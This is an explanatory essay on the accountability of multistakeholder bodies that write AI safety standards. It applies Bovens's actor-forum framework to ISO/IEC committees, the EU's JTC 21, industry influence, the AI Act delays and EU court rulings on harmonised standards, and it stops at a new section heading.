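# Accountability of the Multistakeholder Bodies That Draft AI Safety Standards

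## What accountability means and how AI safety standards are written

AI safety standards describe how developers should test, manage and monitor AI systems to keep them from causing harm. Most come from consortia, industry groups or private standards bodies, such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), whose expert committees agree on a text. Many of these organizations are multistakeholder bodies, meaning that companies, public authorities, researchers and civil society groups all help draft the standards, though not always with equal votes.

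A standard is normally voluntary when published, but it may not stay that way. A European committee, for example, writes standards to support the EU's AI Act, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan a standards authority of their own. Once a law, a court or a large customer relies on a standard, its drafters have helped decide what counts as safe enough. Accountability concerns who can make them explain those decisions, and what happens if the explanation is poor.

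People use "accountability" so loosely that it needs a definition. In *Pathologies of Accountability*, Jonathan Koppell (2005) noted that President George W. Bush had applied the word both to elementary schools and to countries that support terrorism. Mark Bovens (2007) compared the concept to "a dustbin filled with good intentions" in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*.

### A relation between an actor and a forum

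Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, proposes a narrow meaning instead. He defines accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum, which may be a person or an institution, in which the actor has a duty to explain and justify its conduct. The relation runs through three stages. First, the actor informs the forum about what it did. The forum then questions the actor, which may have to supply more information or defend its choices. Finally, the forum passes judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

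Under this definition, accountability requires a forum, an obligation to explain oneself to it, and the forum's power to ask questions. An organisation that publishes an annual report to nobody in particular lacks the forum, and one that explains itself only when it chooses lacks the obligation. A forum that can read an organisation's explanations but cannot question them does not meet the third requirement.

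Scholars have disputed the last stage, and some would count reporting and debate alone as accountability. Bovens argues that if no sanction is possible, the actor is only supplying information. The possibility is enough, so a forum that has never punished anyone can still qualify. Bovens also prefers the word "consequences" to "sanctions", because "sanctions" would exclude ombudsmen, who in many countries cannot punish anyone but often obtain redress. Vetoes and bad publicity both count as consequences. Edith Cresson, a former European commissioner, appeared before two courts after allegations of nepotism and corruption, and lost her reputation and career because of the resulting publicity.

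The forum does not have to impose the consequence itself. For example, an audit office can expose waste at an agency, which leads parliament to press the minister and the minister to press the agency. Bovens calls this diagonal accountability. It is important for standards bodies because many of their reviewers can do little more than publish an opinion.

Bovens sorts forums into five kinds:

- Political forums are elected representatives and, behind them, the voters. Parties and the media can play the same role informally.
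- Legal forums are courts. They apply detailed rules, which makes this the least ambiguous kind of accountability.
- Administrative forums include auditors, inspectors and ombudsmen.
- Professional forums are bodies of peers, such as a medical disciplinary tribunal.
- Social forums are interest groups, charities, customers and the public at large. Bovens is doubtful about these, because they often lack any power to judge or to impose a consequence.

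An organisation that answers to several forums has what Bovens calls the problem of many eyes, because each forum wants different information and applies different criteria. The forums, in turn, face the problem of many hands. Dozens of people may have amended a decision before it takes effect, and some will have left before anyone notices that it was a bad one. Committees are especially prone to this. A forum can hold responsible the organisation as a unit, the person at the top, any member for the conduct of all, or each individual for their own share. Courts and administrative reviewers often choose the organisation, so that they don't have to find out who did what.

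Bovens finds three reasons for accountability in the literature. It gives citizens and their representatives control over those who use public power. It guards against abuse by having other institutions watch the powerful. It also makes organisations learn, because people who must explain their failures have a reason to study them. An arrangement can serve one of these aims well and another badly. Bovens gives the example of EU agencies, which answer to the Court of Justice, the European Ombudsman and an anti-fraud office but have only a very indirect link to elected bodies. The aims can also conflict. Controls strict enough to stop all corruption may lead officials to follow procedure without reflecting on results. A standards committee that had to document every choice for a judge might revise its texts more slowly, which would be a real drawback in a field that moves as fast as AI.

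### Who is entitled to an answer

Bovens's definition leaves open who ought to be the forum. *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics* (Ruth Grant and Robert Keohane, 2005) describes two rival models. Power-holders answer to those who entrusted them with power under the delegation model, and to those affected by their decisions under the participation model.

Their main example is the World Bank. Governments created it and fund it, and the largest financial powers control its executive board. When senior officials such as the economist Joseph Stiglitz badly antagonised the US government, they had to resign. By the logic of delegation, this is how accountability should work. Yet the Bank also speaks of empowering poor people, who have no comparable control over it. The Bank's officials therefore think that they are accountable and their critics in non-governmental organisations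 are not, while the critics think that they themselves are accountable and the Bank is not. Both sides want accountability, but more of it will satisfy neither until they agree on whose accountability they mean.

Standards work has the same split. An engineer on a committee may answer faithfully to the employer or national body that sent her, while the patients, job applicants or bystanders whom an AI system affects have no say. The participation model also has a problem, because there is no obvious limit to who counts as affected. Grant and Keohane point out that it would entitle anyone who buys petrol to take part in the deliberations of OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation. They add that many powerful actors, including multinational companies, never received their power from anyone. A consortium that AI companies set up on their own initiative has no delegator except its founders.

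Grant and Keohane limit accountability more strictly than Bovens does to mechanisms that work after the fact, such as impeachment. They class a presidential veto under checks and balances, which stop an action by requiring someone else's agreement. When a public authority refuses to recognise a finished standard, the refusal resembles a veto on the standard's legal effect. But the authority is also judging drafting work that the committee has completed, and the committee bears the result, so the refusal can reasonably be treated as a consequence in Bovens's sense.

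Koppell distinguishes five meanings of accountability: transparency (revealing the facts), liability (facing consequences), controllability (doing what the principal wants), responsibility (following the rules) and responsiveness (meeting the needs of those served). These can conflict. An organisation that tries to satisfy everyone may obey its overseers one month and court its users the next, and end up displeasing both. Koppell named this condition "multiple accountabilities disorder". The case study was the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a Californian non-profit that manages the internet's domain name system. Governments, businesses and users all expected something different of it.

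One troubled organisation's first four years are weak evidence of a general disorder, and later work has narrowed the claim. *The Challenge of Multiple Accountability* (Thomas Schillemans and Bovens, 2011) examined large Dutch agencies that answered to both a supervisory board and a ministry. The study looked for paralysis and found none. Overlapping reviewers even helped, since each drew out information that another might have missed. But these agencies worked under a clear hierarchy, and the ministry won every conflict with a board that the study found. ICANN had no superior to settle such conflicts. *Dissecting multiple accountabilities* (Marija Aleksovska and Schillemans, 2022) then tested 270 Dutch regulators in an experiment with realistic scenarios. Regulators were more likely to procrastinate or seek help when they answered to more forums or when the forums' demands conflicted, and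 conflict had the stronger effect. A second or third reviewer is therefore probably less of a danger to a standards committee than two reviewers who want incompatible things and no rule about which of them prevails.

### Transparency, participation and legitimacy

ICANN also illustrates how transparency and good complaint handling can fall short of accountability. One World Trust (2007), a London organisation that assesses global institutions, reviewed ICANN's practices. According to ICANN, the reviewers found it very transparent, praised its handling of complaints and made 39 recommendations, most of which it accepted. In *ICANN, Inc.*, Milton Mueller (2009) concluded that the corporation was not accountable to the global public in any significant way.

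Both findings can be true. Transparency makes available the information a forum needs, but it does not create the forum. Someone must still be entitled to read the documents, demand an explanation and act on the answer.

Participation differs from accountability in its timing. People comment on a draft or sit in a working group before a decision is made, whereas decision-makers account for it afterwards. Bovens criticises the European Commission for blurring this distinction when it offered wider consultation as a way to improve accountability, because consultation involves no duty to justify, no judgement and no consequence. Mueller goes further and argues that participation can displace accountability. ICANN's board was free to accept or ignore what the public told it, and could change the channels for public comment. One of its reforms replaced the direct election of some board members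 with an advisory committee and a nominating committee, which gave people more places to express a view but less power to remove board members. This is a hostile reading of ICANN's motives, but the argument does not depend on them, since a sincere board would be just as free to ignore advice.

Legitimacy is the acceptance of a body's authority as rightful. Mueller ties legitimacy to what goes into a decision, such as a fair range of participants, and accountability to what happens after the decision is issued. A committee may be widely trusted without being accountable to anyone, or unpopular but regularly held to account in court.

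Rolf Weber and Shawn Gunnarson (2012), in *A Constitutional Solution for Internet Governance*, concluded that ICANN needed binding, independent accountability, with an outside board of review. All these criticisms describe ICANN before 2016, when it rewrote its bylaws to give its community stronger powers over the board.

### How a committee writes a standard

ISO describes a technical standard as "a formula that describes the best way of doing something". *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (Fort, 2024) groups standards by purpose. They can define terminology, describe processes and management, set methods of measurement, set tests and performance levels for products, or let systems connect with one another. These differences matter for safety because a management standard such as ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, covers how an organisation assigns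 roles and handles the risks of its AI systems, while a performance standard would specify how a particular model must behave before anyone may call it safe. Fort found in 2024 that committees had concentrated on terminology and had begun to work on management, but had done much less on measurement and testing.

ISO and its sister organisation, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), run the best-established international committee on AI, SC 42. Both are private organisations whose members are national standards bodies or committees, one for each country. Each member appoints experts and casts its country's vote, and all votes count equally. Members, rather than the organisations, propose projects, and work starts if enough other members approve.

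Experts then write a committee draft, which circulates within the committee for comment and revision until there is consensus. In ISO and IEC usage, consensus means general agreement without sustained opposition from any important group on a point of substance, and it need not be unanimous. The text then goes to all member bodies as a draft International Standard. ISO (2026) requires approval from at least 75 per cent of the member bodies that vote. The final draft goes to a confirmation vote with the same threshold.

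Countries vote late, after experts have settled most of the wording, so much of the influence lies with those who can afford to attend drafting meetings month after month. *Democratic Deficits in Global AI Governance*, a conference paper on the legitimacy of standards bodies, observes that company representatives and industry experts dominate many of these bodies, and that others often cannot afford to take part. Outsiders may even have trouble reading the finished standards. Fort explains that ISO and IEC fund themselves partly by selling their standards, most of which are behind a paywall. Standards are typically revised every five years, although a committee can start a revision sooner.

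Critics of this arrangement fear capture, where a rule-maker or reviewer serves the industry it deals with instead of the public. A majority of company experts on a committee is a reason to look for capture but does not prove it, because engineers from rival firms often disagree and some want strict rules.

### Why industry sits at the table

The usual defence of industry participation is that industry has the expertise. *Embodied AI* (2025), a policy paper on robots and other AI systems with physical bodies, makes a typical version of this argument. Classical safety tests rely on an engineer being able to repeat a situation and work through all the possibilities. A robot in a busy kitchen or street never meets quite the same situation twice, so evidence of its safety has to be statistical, and the people who know how to gather it are largely those who build the machines. They can also move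 faster than a large international body. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) says that standards take years to update while AI capabilities change within months. One could add that a committee with no builders on it may ask for tests that nobody can run.

This is a strong argument for including company engineers in the drafting, a weaker one for letting them decide alone, and a still weaker one for letting their employers review the outcome. *Democratic Deficits in Global AI Governance* accepts that societies have good reason to delegate to experts, as they do with central banks, but sets conditions. The experts should be free of undue influence from vested interests, reason soundly, draw on a wide range of knowledge, and leave a proper role for democratic control. Company experts can often meet the knowledge condition, but independence is harder when their employer sells the product that the standard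 will govern.

Around 1940 the political scientists Carl Friedrich and Herman Finer argued over how to keep officials responsible. As Schillemans and Bovens retell it, Friedrich thought government had grown too complex for simple orders and punishments, and relied heavily on professional norms and a personal sense of responsibility. Finer wanted arrangements for correction and punishment, up to dismissal. The expertise defence of standards committees follows Friedrich in holding that engineers can be trusted because they know the subject and have their own professional standards. Finer would reply that professional conscience is valuable but that somebody should still have the power to dismiss the engineers.

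Anyone who sides with Finer still faces a practical difficulty, because a reviewer who does not understand the technology will miss what matters. Fort suggests that government AI safety institutes, which have their own technical staff and are part of the state, could help.

### How a voluntary text gains force

A standard gains force most directly when a law refers to it. Fort notes that standards are mostly voluntary but can become binding once policymakers refer to them in regulation. A law may require companies to follow a named standard. Or it may accept the standard as sufficient for compliance while allowing other methods, in which case most companies will follow the standard because it is the safer choice. Some governments go further and give a private body ongoing responsibility for writing rules. The United States has done this with accounting standards since the New Deal, as *Accountability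 in accounting?* (2005) recounts. *Frontier AI Auditing* lists other American precedents for private bodies with government authority: the PCAOB, which oversees company auditors, FINRA, which polices securities brokers, and NERC, which sets reliability rules for the electricity grid.

Standards can also affect liability. When somebody sues over an injury, a court may have to decide whether the maker took reasonable care, and a published standard is useful evidence of what careful makers do. Following the standard gives a company part of a defence, while a company that ignored it will have to explain why. In procurement, a ministry or hospital group can write a standard into its tender, and a supplier that does not comply cannot win the contract. Customers, investors and insurers can also press companies to comply before any formal requirement exists. *Frontier AI Auditing* treats this pressure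 as a useful stopgap.

All these routes change how a standards body answers for its work. Mueller distinguishes four ways to keep an organisation in check: voting its leaders out, leaving for a competitor, appealing to an outside authority and speaking up within it. Open standards bodies rely mainly on people speaking up, and they have reason to listen because nobody has to adopt a bad standard. Mueller thinks an outside authority would find it hard to second-guess the technical judgement of a consensus committee, so accountability depends largely on the freedom to reject a standard. Once a law or a dominant customer requires the standard, companies lose most of that freedom, and the public never had much of it. This weakens the main check on the standards body, so some other forum has to provide the accountability that is lost.

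### Five questions and an invented committee

Whether such a forum exists is something one can check. Bovens's definition yields five questions to ask of any body that drafts standards:

1. Who must answer?
2. To whom?
3. What can the reviewer see?
4. What can the reviewer ask and judge?
5. What can the reviewer do?

Suppose six AI developers set up a committee to write a standard for testing models before release. Fourteen of its twenty experts work for the six companies, and the others come from universities, a testing laboratory and a consumer group. An early draft requires a developer to delay a release if the model scores above a fixed level on a test of dangerous capabilities. The final draft lets each developer choose the level, and the consumer group objects in writing. Under the committee's rules, a panel of five senior employees of the companies reviews every final draft and may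 send it back.

The committee must answer to the panel, to which its chair presents the draft, and so in effect to the six companies. This is consistent with the delegation model, because the companies set up the committee and pay for it. People whom a dangerous model might harm have no forum in which to hold the committee to account.

The panel can see everything, because the committee gives it the drafts, the minutes, the votes and the consumer group's objection, and also posts them all online. A reviewer who measured only transparency would give the committee the highest score.

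The rules also let the panel ask any question, including why the fixed level disappeared. But the panel members already know, since their own colleagues requested the change, and a member who called it unjustified would be criticizing the policy of the company that decides her salary and promotion. The panel asks about two points of wording and approves the draft. The rules allow it to send the text back, but everyone on the committee knows that it will not.

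*LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in applications of language models, warns that a governance committee can exist and meet without any recorded case of its changing a decision. It is sensible to look for such a case, but an empty record is ambiguous, because an actor who expects a rejection may fix the problem beforehand and leave no trace. The Dutch boards that Schillemans and Bovens studied hardly ever used their formal sanctions. Agency managers insisted that the boards were influential all the same, but struggled to give convincing examples. In another case, a Dutch board plainly opposed a risky investment, then formally approved it because the ministry wanted the deal. The board had the facts and had reached a judgement, but no consequence followed.

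The reviewers' independence is easier to check than their influence. *Who Can Say No?* (2026), which proposes an independent body to examine who controls advanced AI, judges independence by who can remove a member and who pays them. The invented panel fails both tests. If the committee replaced it with five people whom the companies did not employ and could not dismiss, and paid them from a fund the companies did not control, the new panel would ask the question about the fixed level. The same engineers would still write the draft, so no expertise would be lost.

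The new panel might have no power to send anything back. The body that *Who Can Say No?* proposes could not stop a company either, but it would judge the answers it receives and publish its reasons, so the public could see when anyone goes ahead without a good answer. On Bovens's account that can be enough, provided that publicity has bad consequences for the actor. The six companies have a reason to restore the fixed level if a regulator, an insurer or a large customer acts on the panel's findings. Otherwise, they can post the criticism online beside the minutes and release their models as planned.

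## The European committee that writes standards for the AI Act

The EU's AI Act places strict requirements on high-risk AI systems, including many used by employers, schools and operators of critical infrastructure. Their developers must manage risks, use suitable training data and allow for human oversight, but the Act leaves open how much of each is enough. EU legislators left most of that detail to a technical committee called JTC 21.

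CEN, the European Committee for Standardization, and CENELEC, its sister organisation for electrical technology, set up a joint committee, JTC 21, in June 2021. Like ISO, both are private organisations made up of national standards bodies, and Denmark's member body runs the committee's secretariat, according to CEN-CENELEC. The European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for AI standards in 2023, before the Act passed, and amended the request in 2025 to fit the final law. The subjects requested include risk management, transparency, human oversight, cybersecurity and quality management.

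JTC 21 is writing harmonised standards, which are European standards that the Commission requests to support an EU law. If the Commission approves a standard and cites it in the EU's Official Journal, companies that follow it gain a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities presume they comply with the legal requirement the standard covers. Most developers of high-risk systems can also assess their own compliance without an outside inspector, so a standard may be the most detailed test their product has to pass.

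The EU has relied on harmonised standards since the 1980s, mainly for the safety of products such as toys and medical devices. The AI Act is the first law to use these standards for fundamental rights as well, according to two French academics cited in *Bias baked in* (2025), by Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate lobbying. Engineers can measure how easily a toy catches fire, but they can't decide from their training alone how much bias to tolerate in a hiring system, because that is partly a moral and legal question.

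### From a request to a published standard

ITS Standards' *How we work*, a guide to European transport standards, describes the usual CEN procedure. With the additions that apply to AI, it runs as follows:

1. The Commission sends a request, and CEN and CENELEC decide whether to accept it.
2. National standards bodies, such as DIN in Germany and AFNOR in France, appoint experts. A company usually pays a membership fee to a national body and then asks to join its delegation. Nobody can stop a draft at this stage, but the appointments determine who will write it.
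3. The experts write the text in one of five working groups, where they speak for themselves and their employers and not for their countries. The head of the group, known as the convenor, judges whether they have reached consensus. CEN's *Enquiry/Formal Vote* defines consensus much as ISO does, so sustained opposition from an important interest can hold up a draft if the convenor recognises it as such.
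4. The committee's chair and secretary approve the draft for consultation. Commission officials also assess AI standards at this point. They have no veto, but there is little use in going ahead with a text that the Commission will later refuse to cite.
5. The draft goes to a public enquiry. Anyone in a member country can comment through the national standards body, even without belonging to it. The national bodies also vote, and they can reject the draft.
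6. The experts revise the draft in response to the comments, and the national bodies hold a formal vote. Unlike at ISO, the votes of large countries count for more. Nobody may change the technical content after this vote.
7. CEN and CENELEC publish the standard. As SBS's *How are standards drafted* explains, every national body must then adopt it and withdraw any national standard that conflicts with it. The Commission decides whether to cite it.

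Under CEN's *Voting policy* (2024), a vote with no clear outcome can go to the Technical Board, which oversees all the standards work. If the board's delegates cannot agree, some of them settle the matter by weighted vote.

The national bodies therefore hold most of the power to reject a draft. In Bovens's terms, they are the committee's main forum during drafting, because their delegates can read the drafts, question the experts and vote the text down. Seven Commission officials are registered as observers, five of them from the unit that supervises the AI Act. They attend meetings and explain the law but cannot vote. The consumer, labour, environmental and small-business groups that the EU pays to take part cannot vote either.

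### The dispute over who sits on the committee

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of the experts, and their code of conduct restricts what participants may reveal about one another. The European Ombudsman has taken up complaints about this secrecy, most recently in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

Corporate Europe Observatory had no official list of JTC 21's members, so it searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned the committee and added others named in posts or conference programmes. Of the 143 people it found, 54 worked for companies and 24 for consultancies, together 55 per cent. Another 23 came from universities and think tanks, and 13 (9 per cent) from civil society. Most of the companies had only one representative, but Microsoft, IBM and Huawei each had four.

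In January 2025, the European Commission told Corporate Europe Observatory that industry "still represents the majority of participants" and defended this as normal for highly technical standards. But a year later, in a reply to the Ombudsman, it cited a questionnaire that a group within JTC 21 had sent to the experts in March 2025. The Commission wrote that the results showed that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts.

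The two counts probably differ because they covered different people and sorted them differently. Membership may also have changed a little between the counts, but probably not enough to explain the difference.

The LinkedIn search certainly missed many members. The Commission estimated in early 2025 that more than 200 experts were involved, and CADE's *European experts convene in Stavanger to harmonise AI standards* reports over 300 attendees at a meeting that May. Consultants may also be more likely than civil servants to advertise their membership online, because mentioning the committee can win them clients and civil servants gain little from it. Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to expect such a bias.

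Experts who care about inclusiveness may have been more likely to answer the questionnaire, which would skew its results. The Commission's reply does not give the number of answers or the share of each group. The full results are on a platform that requires a login, so outsiders cannot check them.

Consultants are probably the largest source of confusion. Corporate Europe Observatory counted them alongside industry, but a self-employed consultant filling in a questionnaire could reasonably have chosen "independent". Reclassifying a few consultants could reverse the headline finding. Of the 143 people, 65 (45 per cent) worked for neither a company nor a consultancy. If all 65 fell into the Commission's four categories and seven of the 24 consultants called themselves independent, the total would be 72, just over half.

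The labels matter because consultants do not have to declare publicly whose interests they represent. Several of Corporate Europe Observatory's sources suspected that large companies pay consultants to join national bodies in countries where the companies have no office. A consultant with such a client would not actually be independent. The two figures support only the conclusion that companies and consultants together make up roughly half of the committee.

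### Numbers and influence

Even an exact count of the experts would not show who shapes the text, because some can give much more time than others. National committees often have dozens of members, but an officer on one national AI committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people follow the work and at most five write the standards.

Participants who bring a written text also have an advantage. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a longtime participant in standard-setting, explained that a draft often starts with a blank page and a call for contributions. A company can submit its existing internal policy, and everyone else then comments on that text. Drafts also often start from existing standards. More than a third of the standards that JTC 21 was developing closely resembled ISO and IEC texts. Corporate Europe Observatory found a named editor for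 seven of those texts, and six of these editors came from companies.

A multinational can also join the national standards body of every country where it has a branch. One expert with long experience recalled seeing people from seven countries raise their hands to make very similar points, and later learning that they all had the same line manager. A convenor who has to judge consensus could easily mistake this for broad agreement.

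The national votes are open to industry influence. Each national body decides its position in a "mirror committee" of its own members, and only some bodies publish their committee's membership. In France, industry makes up more than half of the mirror committee and civil society 4 per cent. In the Netherlands, 30 of the 52 members come from industry. The British committee, which still takes part despite Brexit, has 89 members, two of them from civil society. Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three national delegations. Delegates must present their committee's position rather than their employer's, but they help to form that position. One JTC 21 expert also pointed out that a delegate can support a proposal half-heartedly or abstain in a way that encourages others to object.

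The forum that judges the drafts therefore includes many colleagues of the people who wrote them. It is a little like the panel of company employees in the invented example, but a mirror committee also includes academics and officials, who have reasons to object.

All of this evidence about influence comes from interviews that an organisation opposed to corporate influence conducted with just over ten people, several of them anonymous. Published membership lists support its account of who belongs to the national committees, but no comparable record confirms what happens in meetings. However, civil society experts said in the interviews that they were making a difference in the working groups, where active participants can shape the consensus without a vote. Sebastian Hallensleben, who then chaired JTC 21, confirmed on the record that large corporations usually have more resources than non-profit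 groups, and that many participants preferred descriptions of best practice to enforceable requirements.

The Commission replies that the work needs technical experts and that companies will be the main users of the standards. Both points justify industry's role in drafting the standards more than its role in the national committees that vote on them.

### Public money for consumer, labour and other groups

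The EU funds four organisations to balance industry in standards work. Officials call them Annex III organisations, after the annex of the EU's standardisation regulation that sets the criteria for them. The Commission's reply lists their average yearly grants and their roles in JTC 21:

| Organisation | Represents | Average yearly EU grant | Role in JTC 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Business Standards (SBS) | Small and medium-sized companies | €1.65 million | Convenes the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment |
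| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million | Has experts in every working group and co-chairs the Inclusiveness task group |
| Environmental Coalition on Standards (ECOS) | Environmental interests | €833,000 | Follows the work but seems to take little part in technical discussions |
| European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) | Workers | €366,000 | Leads the Inclusiveness task group and is active in several working groups |

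The grants total about €4.2 million a year, but they cover all of the organisations' standards work, not only AI. Natalia Giorgi of ETUC told Corporate Europe Observatory that attending the meetings and consolidating feedback is a full-time job. A 2025 Commission evaluation found that EU funding covers most of the four groups' costs, but that they still struggle with the length of the process and the expense of taking part.

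SBS probably holds the most powerful of these posts. Its convenor judges consensus on some of the most important AI standards, which may matter more from day to day than a vote. But SBS represents companies, some of which will have to follow the standards. Those companies have good reason to oppose rules that only a multinational could afford to follow, and sometimes also rules that would protect the public at their expense.

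Other civil society groups take part without this status, including the children's rights charity 5Rights and Equinet, a network of equality bodies. Newcomers can struggle to get started. An expert from one non-profit said it took nine months just to get access to documents. The four funded groups also have no automatic right to attend the ISO and IEC committee on AI, where part of the text originates.

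SBS and ETUC proposed the Inclusiveness task group, which JTC 21 created in January 2023. The group meets monthly, ran the disputed questionnaire and has suggested ways to broaden participation. It also produces a public newsletter with about 500 subscribers, and much of what outsiders know about the committee's progress comes from it. But the task group has no power to make a working group explain a decision. The projects are also confidential, so the newsletter refers readers to their national standards bodies for details of the drafts.

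### Late standards and a faster procedure

JTC 21 was supposed to finish its work by August 2025. That April, Euronews (2025) reported that CEN and CENELEC expected the work to run into 2026. A presentation from later in 2025, held in the Council of the EU's files, projected the first standards for the second half of 2026. The requirements for high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026, so companies might have had to comply before they could read the standards.

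Sources give different causes for the delay. The presentation mentioned the complexity of the subject, the time that consensus takes and the large number of experts who had never drafted a standard. Commission officials blamed a shortage of technical expertise. Corporate Europe Observatory reported that an argument over whether to adopt an ISO and IEC management standard had delayed the work by more than a year. Some of its interviewees suspected large technology companies of deliberately causing delays to keep the work at the international level, but offered no proof.

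These explanations are awkward for both the critics of industry and the Commission. The wider participation that the critics had wanted seems to have brought in people who needed time to learn the work. The Commission defends industry's role because industry has expertise, yet it found expertise lacking in a committee where industry was already well represented.

ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) describes how the Technical Board intervened in autumn 2025. On 30 September the board postponed new projects unrelated to the Commission's request. In mid-October it asked JTC 21 to have small groups of already active experts finish the six most delayed drafts. It also allowed CEN and CENELEC to publish a standard without a formal vote if the vote at the public enquiry was positive.

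The small drafting groups reduce the role of the working groups, which receive the six drafts only "for information and final comments". Several key participants opposed this departure from the usual consensus process, according to MLex's *AI standards diversion consensus is ‘exceptional,’ EU standard-setters say* (2025). The chair of JTC 21 responded with an implementation plan that took the experts' concerns into account.

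Dropping the formal vote has a larger effect on everyone outside the committee. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) confirmed that, without that vote, the experts will address comments from the enquiry in the next version of the standard. Suppose a disability group comments during the enquiry that a test for bias overlooks disabled job applicants. Normally, the experts consider the comment and can correct the test before the formal vote. Under the faster procedure, a positive vote at the enquiry lets CEN and CENELEC publish the test as it stands, and the group has to wait for a revision. If the Commission cites the standard in the meantime, companies can use the faulty test to show that they comply with the law.

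This is a serious loss because the enquiry is the only stage at which the general public can comment. National bodies can still vote against the draft, but they may not reject a standard that companies urgently need over a single flaw. The Commission's assessment offers some protection, but it takes place before the public has commented.

CEN and CENELEC called the measures exceptional and temporary, and stressed that every draft would still go through a working group and a public enquiry. A late standard also does not help anyone who wants to comply. But skipping the formal vote may become routine. Under CEN's *Improving the EN Development Process*, which covers all new projects, a committee has six weeks after a positive enquiry to choose between a formal vote and publication. If the committee does not reply, CEN publishes the standard without a vote.

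The first AI Act standard, EN 18286, apparently took the longer route. It covers the quality management systems of companies that provide AI. The working group agreed on the draft unanimously in October 2025, and the enquiry ran until 22 January 2026. The catalogue entry in iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) records that a formal approval vote closed on 11 June. CEN and CENELEC announced publication in July in *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), and the Commission cited the standard in October.

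### New dates for the AI Act

By then the EU had changed the law to allow for the delay. In November 2025 the Commission had proposed that the rules for high-risk systems start to apply only once standards and other support were available. Under that proposal, the pace of a private committee would have helped determine when those rules took effect.

Parliament and the member states chose fixed dates instead. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus Deal Reached* (2026), the rules for stand-alone systems in areas such as hiring and education were due to apply on 2 August 2026 and now apply from 2 December 2027. For AI in products already covered by their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices and toys, the date moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) gives the late standards as one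 reason for the change, along with the lack of alternative guidance and the slow creation of national authorities.

The delay mainly harms the people the rules are meant to protect. A person unfairly rejected by a hiring system will wait 16 months longer for the Act's safeguards, while the companies that sell such systems, including some with employees on JTC 21, get more time. These companies therefore have a reason to welcome slow drafting, though this does not show that any of them caused it. Fixed dates weaken the incentive because the requirements will apply even if the standards are not ready.

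JTC 21 lost some control over six drafts. The Commission could have gone further by adopting its own technical rules, known as common specifications, which the AI Act allows when harmonised standards are missing or inadequate. It told the Ombudsman in 2026 that it had no plans to do so, but would reconsider if the finished standards fell short.

Calea Europeană's *Comisia Europeană propune modernizarea standardizării europene, piatră de temelie a pieței unice* describes changes to the standardisation regulation that the Commission proposed in October 2026. Standards requested by the Commission would have clearer deadlines, and the law would clarify when the Commission may use common specifications instead. European and national standards bodies would have stronger duties to include small companies, civil society, academics and public authorities. The Commission expects the average time to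 develop a standard to fall from six years to four.

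## Court rulings that made European standards part of EU law

Private organisations write European standards, and companies can choose whether to follow them. In *James Elliott Construction Limited v Irish Asphalt Limited* (2016), a case about crushed stone, the Court of Justice of the European Union nevertheless held that a harmonised standard forms part of EU law once the Commission has cited it. In 2024 the Court added that the public must be able to read such standards for free. Both rulings rest on the presumption of conformity, which the AI Act also uses, so their reasoning should extend to EN 18286, the AI standard that the Commission cited in October 2026.

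### A cracked building in Dublin

James Elliott Construction built a youth centre in Ballymun, Dublin, with floors laid on crushed stone supplied by Irish Asphalt. Cracks appeared in the floors and ceilings and made the building unusable. Elliott paid €1.5 million for repairs and sued Irish Asphalt in 2008.

Ireland's High Court found in 2011 that pyrite, a mineral in the stone, had caused the damage. Tests on stone from the building showed that its sulphur content did not meet EN 13242:2002, a harmonised standard that CEN had written at the Commission's request and Ireland had adopted as a national standard. Irish Asphalt had therefore broken its duty to supply goods of merchantable quality. The company appealed, and the Supreme Court rejected its arguments under Irish law, but questions about the European standard remained.

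National courts can refer such questions to the Court of Justice, which interprets EU law and leaves the national court to decide the case. This procedure, called a preliminary ruling, covers only EU law, so the Irish judges first had to ask whether the Court could interpret a text by CEN. They also asked whether only the standard's own tests at the time of supply could prove a breach, and whether a judge had to presume that stone made to the standard was fit for sale.

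### Why a private text counted as EU law

The Court had already interpreted texts that implemented EU law but came from bodies outside the EU's institutions, even when those texts were not legally binding. It gave two reasons for treating harmonised standards as texts of this kind.

One reason the Court treated European standards as part of EU law was their legal effect. After the Commission published the reference to EN 13242 in the Official Journal, stone that met the standard was presumed to conform. It could carry the CE mark and be sold anywhere in the EU, and no member state could impose extra requirements on it. When Germany imposed extra requirements on other construction products, the Commission took it to court and won. Producers could prove compliance by other means, but the Court thought this did not cancel the standard's legal effects.

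The Court's other reason was that the writing of a harmonised standard is "initiated, managed and monitored by the Commission". For EN 13242, the Commission set out which products and properties to cover. CEN had to get its work programme approved, send yearly progress reports with the latest drafts, and submit the final text for a check.

That account fits the official procedure better than the daily work of a committee such as JTC 21, where experts write the text and Commission officials observe without a vote. But the argument rests on the Commission's decision to publish a standard's reference, which gives the standard legal force and makes the Commission answerable for it in court, even though other people wrote the text.

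The rest of the judgment limited the legal effect of standards. The directive on construction products dealt only with access to the market, so EN 13242 did not bind an Irish judge on how or when to test stone in a contract dispute. The presumption of conformity also did not require the judge to find the stone merchantable. By the same logic, the seller of a hiring system probably could not defeat a customer's contract claim merely by showing that the system met a cited standard, though this is uncertain because the AI Act has wider aims than the construction directive.

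Lawyers disagree about how much the ruling changed. Cuccuru, in *The Public and Private Sides of Harmonized Standards*, thought it prepared the way for European judges to deal much more closely with technical standards. The *Legal opinion on the European system of harmonised standards* (2024) takes the narrow view that harmonised standards are part of EU law only for the purpose of preliminary rulings. That view is hard to reconcile with the Court's next major judgment, which did not involve a preliminary ruling.

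### The right to read a cited standard

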